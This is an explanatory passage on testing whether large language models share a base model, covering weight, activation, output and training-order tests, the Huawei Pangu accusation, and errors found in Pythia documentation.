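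Of the 210 pairs among the 21 models, 69 were related, and the test detected all of them. The table compares several models with Llama 2 7B. The third column gives the logarithm of the difference between each model's next-token probabilities and Llama 2 7B's, so a less negative number means a larger difference.

| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | Difference in outputs (log) | p-value from weights |
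|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, the previous generation | no | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

CodeLlama and Llemma both descend from Llama 2, but their outputs differ more from Llama 2's than the outputs of the two unrelated models do. Llemma's origin was still unmistakable in its weights after training on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

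The investigator sets the test's false-positive rate by choosing a p-value cutoff, so a cutoff of 1% wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. As a check, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, well above that cutoff.

### Hiding a model's origin

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by renumbering its neurons. If every connection moves with its neuron, the model's outputs don't change. In the four-neuron example, a copied layer could then produce the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 and a correlation of zero, even though each neuron has an almost perfect match.

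Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. In Llama-style models, each neuron multiplies two signals, called "gate" and "up", so anyone who renumbers the neurons has to move both the same way. The test pairs the two models' neurons once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, then correlates the two pairings. For the disguised copy, both pairings are 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation is 1 again.

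This version has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It also detected a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers replaced one layer's neurons with new random ones and trained them to imitate the old layer.

The second test works on pruned models too. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with every layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They matched all 28 of the smaller model's layers and worked out that Meta had removed layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. In the more heavily pruned 1B model, they matched only 13 of the 16 layers, but that was still ample evidence of its origin.

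HuRef, an earlier method, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that simple disguises cancel out. Zhu and colleagues defeated it by rotating the weights in a copy of Llama 2 and changing the numbers that rescale activations between layers. The copy's outputs stayed identical to the original's, but HuRef's three similarity scores for the two models fell to between 0.08 and 0.10, about the same as for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues' own second test still identified the copy.

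A very low p-value isn't enough to tell whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. It also doesn't prove that they share a pretrained checkpoint, because two models pretrained separately from the same random weights would also violate the null hypothesis, though commercial developers rarely create such pairs.

### Comparing activations

A company could also let an auditor compare its model's activations without releasing the weights. *REEF* (2024) introduced a method that runs the same texts through two models and compares the results with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per text and each column shifted to average zero. Then

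CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

REEF's score is close to 1 when texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that reordering, rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't change the score, so renumbering neurons won't hide a shared base. According to *ImF* (2025), REEF also still works after further fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models.

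*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which HuRef and REEF both picked the correct base for all 48 derived models from six families. But the correct base was always among the options, so the test doesn't measure how often the methods would link a model to a base it never used.

REEF's use of 200 texts could be a serious problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated activations with 200 texts and 8,192 values per text. With so many values, the activations for any two texts are almost at right angles, so every text is about equally unlike every other in both models, and this shared pattern produces a high score. For purely random activations, the score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of texts and *d* the number of values per text, which here gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976.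 A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. Without the correction, a high score means little unless models known to be unrelated score much lower on the same texts.

### Comparing outputs

When a model is available only through an interface, an investigator can check how often it picks the same next word as a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) did this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, using short random prompts with no obvious continuation. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they concluded that two models were related only if the model agreed significantly more often with the suspected parent than with every one of a set of unrelated control models.

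Nikolić and colleagues tried this method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it detected were real, and it detected 80–90% of those that existed. They expect it to fail after heavy fine-tuning, and to produce false alarms when unrelated models have similar training data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false positive from a test that judges whether two models are related by how often they agree. Pythia-1.4B agreed with a model trained separately on a deduplicated copy of the same data on 79.8% of prompts, but with one of its own fine-tuned versions on only 77.1%. The test would have classified the separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

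Distillation makes this problem worse because it trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama models, for example, learned from R1's reasoning but have none of its weights. An investigator who inferred a shared base from their similar reasoning style would be wrong, because the similarity comes from training on R1's text.

A model's own account of its identity is no more reliable. The Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers identified itself as Gemma. A developer can also use a system prompt to tell a model what to call itself.

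### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose an output test in which similar training data can't produce a false match. It relies on what they call palimpsestic memorization, the tendency of models to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they trained on late than to text they trained on early.

Suppose the Allen Institute suspects that a company built its model on Olmo. The null hypothesis is that the company's model is independent of the random order in which Olmo's training documents appeared. A model trained separately on the very same documents satisfies this hypothesis, because it has no reason to favor the documents that happened to come late in Olmo's training. The institute would then:

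1. Draw random passages from Olmo's training data and note when each appeared.
2. Get the suspect model's log-probability for each passage.
3. Subtract the log-probability from a third model known to be independent, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these differences and the passages' positions in training.
5. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

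The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on *r*√*n*, where *r* is the correlation and *n* is the number of passages. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a value of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. A million passages give a value of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

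Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and got p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but four, which were among the smallest models they tested. The test truly failed to detect three of those four, which had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Twelve OLMo derivatives all had p-values below 10⁻⁴. Six models that had not trained on either of the tested Pythia data orders all had p-values above 0.1.

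Further training weakens the signal but doesn't quickly erase it. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, one OLMo model still showed traces of the order in which it first saw its data, although detecting them took 256 million tokens of queries. The test can also work when the interface returns only text, because the investigator can estimate probabilities by sampling. At May 2025 prices, querying a model like GPT-4.1 mini would have cost about $179.

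The main obstacle is that an investigator needs the base model's training data and its order. Anyone can get these for Pythia and OLMo, but for most models only the developer has them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Even then, outsiders couldn't compare two closed models directly and would have to test each one against the same suspected base.

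### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, from the weights of Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5-14B without saying so. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues measure how widely the weights vary in each layer. For each of the four attention weight matrices in a layer, they compute the standard deviation of its weights. This gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. They rescale each curve to the same average and spread, then correlate it with the other model's corresponding curve.

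The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the feed-forward layers also matched closely. Yoon and colleagues checked the method on known derivatives, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model. The derivatives' curves stayed close to those of the original models. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but Yoon and colleagues suggest that Huawei could have given the unmatched tokens new random weights.

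HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, a day after HonestAGI posted its paper. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai reported that the lab also said its team had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder later reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

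The copyright notice is weak evidence of a shared base, because a team can reuse the code that runs a model without using its weights, and Huawei acknowledged using others' code. Training on Ascend chips doesn't settle the question either, since a developer can load another company's weights onto any hardware.

The correlation of 0.927 is more suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' tests provide. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighboring layers tend to be alike, so two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever their origin. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 between Qwen models of different sizes, which Alibaba generally pretrained separately. Their checks on known derivatives show that the method can recognize related models, but not how often it would flag two unrelated models with similar designs and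 training recipes.

The accusation is therefore plausible but unproven. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could use a neuron-matching test to compare Pangu's experts with Qwen's dense layers. A negative result might not rule out a shared base, because Huawei says in its documentation that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as much as Llemma's extra training. Huawei could make a stronger case by releasing a checkpoint from the first steps of pretraining.

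If HonestAGI is right, Pangu shares a base with every model built on Qwen2.5-14B, including DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Training Pangu on that model's answers would then meet the shared-initialization condition, even though the two models' names suggest no connection.

### Hidden transmission as a lineage test

Hidden transmission could help identify a shared base. An investigator would give the suspected base a preference for owls, have it write lists of numbers, filter them, and fine-tune the other model on them. If that model also came to prefer owls, that would suggest a shared base. The test requires access to a fine-tuning service but not to the weights. Transmission between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 led Cloud and colleagues to suspect that the two share a checkpoint.

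A very large effect is still good evidence of a shared base. In Tang and colleagues' number-list experiments, about 48% of students that were copies of the teacher's Pythia model gained more than 35 percentage points. Fewer than 1% did when the two models differed in both random start and data order. On these figures, such a gain is at least about 50 times as likely between copies as between separately pretrained models.

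The comparison assumes that the investigator runs one test and reports it. Someone who tries hundreds of settings and reports the largest gain will sometimes get a large one from unrelated models. The largest gain in the second group was 61 points. A small gain is much weaker evidence of a shared base, because small gains also occurred between models that differed in size or architecture.

A failure to transfer is weak evidence by itself that two models have different bases. Some preferences don't pass even between exact copies, and some checkpoints learn little from any teacher, including a copy of themselves. An investigator should first confirm that the preference passes from the suspected base to a copy of itself, then try several preferences and repeat the test on models known to be unrelated. The training data should be number lists, because ordinary prose and the teacher's probabilities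 can pass traits between unrelated models more easily.

### When the documentation is wrong

Published records of a model's origin can be wrong even when the developer has tried to be fully open. By comparing saved checkpoints, Tang and colleagues found that the PolyPythia models called weight-seed 1, 2 and 3 shared Pythia-160M's starting weights despite their labels.

Pythia-160M has 148 tables of weights, 50 of which start with random values. At step 0, these 50 differed from the original model's by about √2 times their own size, as independent random numbers would. At step 1, they were identical to the original's.

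The researchers then confirmed that the finished models descended from the step 1 weights. The table of token weights contains spare rows for tokens that never occur in any text. Training data can't change these rows, which only shrink by a common factor during training. In all three models, the spare rows at the end of training pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1, with cosine similarities above 0.999999997.

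Tang and colleagues found the leftover calculation in the program that updates the weights after they saw unexpectedly weak transfer between these models and the original. The direction of the first real update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, when it should have been close to 1.

The data orders were mislabelled too. In the first steps of training, some rare tokens haven't appeared yet, so their embedding rows haven't changed, and the set of unchanged rows identifies the data order. Three other PolyPythia models, data-seed 1, 2 and 3, should have had the same data orders as three further models in the collection, but none did. Tang and colleagues had to pretrain new models to make the comparison that correct labels would have allowed.

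Kuditipudi and colleagues used their training-order test to find a separate error. The documentation for one 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model says it trained on data without duplicates. The test found no trace of that data's order but did find the order of the original data, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers caught these errors because the Pythia project published its checkpoints and training data. Most developers publish neither, so similar mistakes in their records would be much harder to find.

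### Datasets with no recorded author

Sometimes a developer has a collection of generated answers but no record of which model wrote them, so the teacher is unknown. Weight tests don't help until someone proposes a candidate teacher. A statement in the data such as "I am ChatGPT" isn't enough to identify the teacher, because another model may have learned that sentence from ChatGPT's answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues adapted their test to work from text alone. The simpler version counts short phrases that the text shares with a candidate model's training data, then checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. For text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Reasoning datasets can contain billions of tokens, so they can be long enough for this test.

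The more sensitive version repeats the last part of the candidate's training several times with the documents in a different order. If the candidate wrote the text, it should assign the text a higher probability than the reordered versions do. With existing OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, although the results varied widely.

In experiments with very small models, this version of the test lost its statistical power once the candidate had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as it saw in pretraining. An assistant's later training can exceed that. For example, the two short stages after Olmo 3 32B's main pretraining already amounted to nearly 4% of its tokens. Using another model to rewrite the training data, as was done for Sky-T1's dataset, could make the traces even harder to detect.

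Both versions also require the candidate's training data in the order it was used, so outsiders who suspect a Qwen, Kimi or GPT model can't use them. A dataset's creator can avoid the problem by recording which model and checkpoint wrote each answer and any model that later rewrote it. The record should also include the pretrained checkpoint behind each of those models, since readers can't tell it from a name like QwQ-32B.
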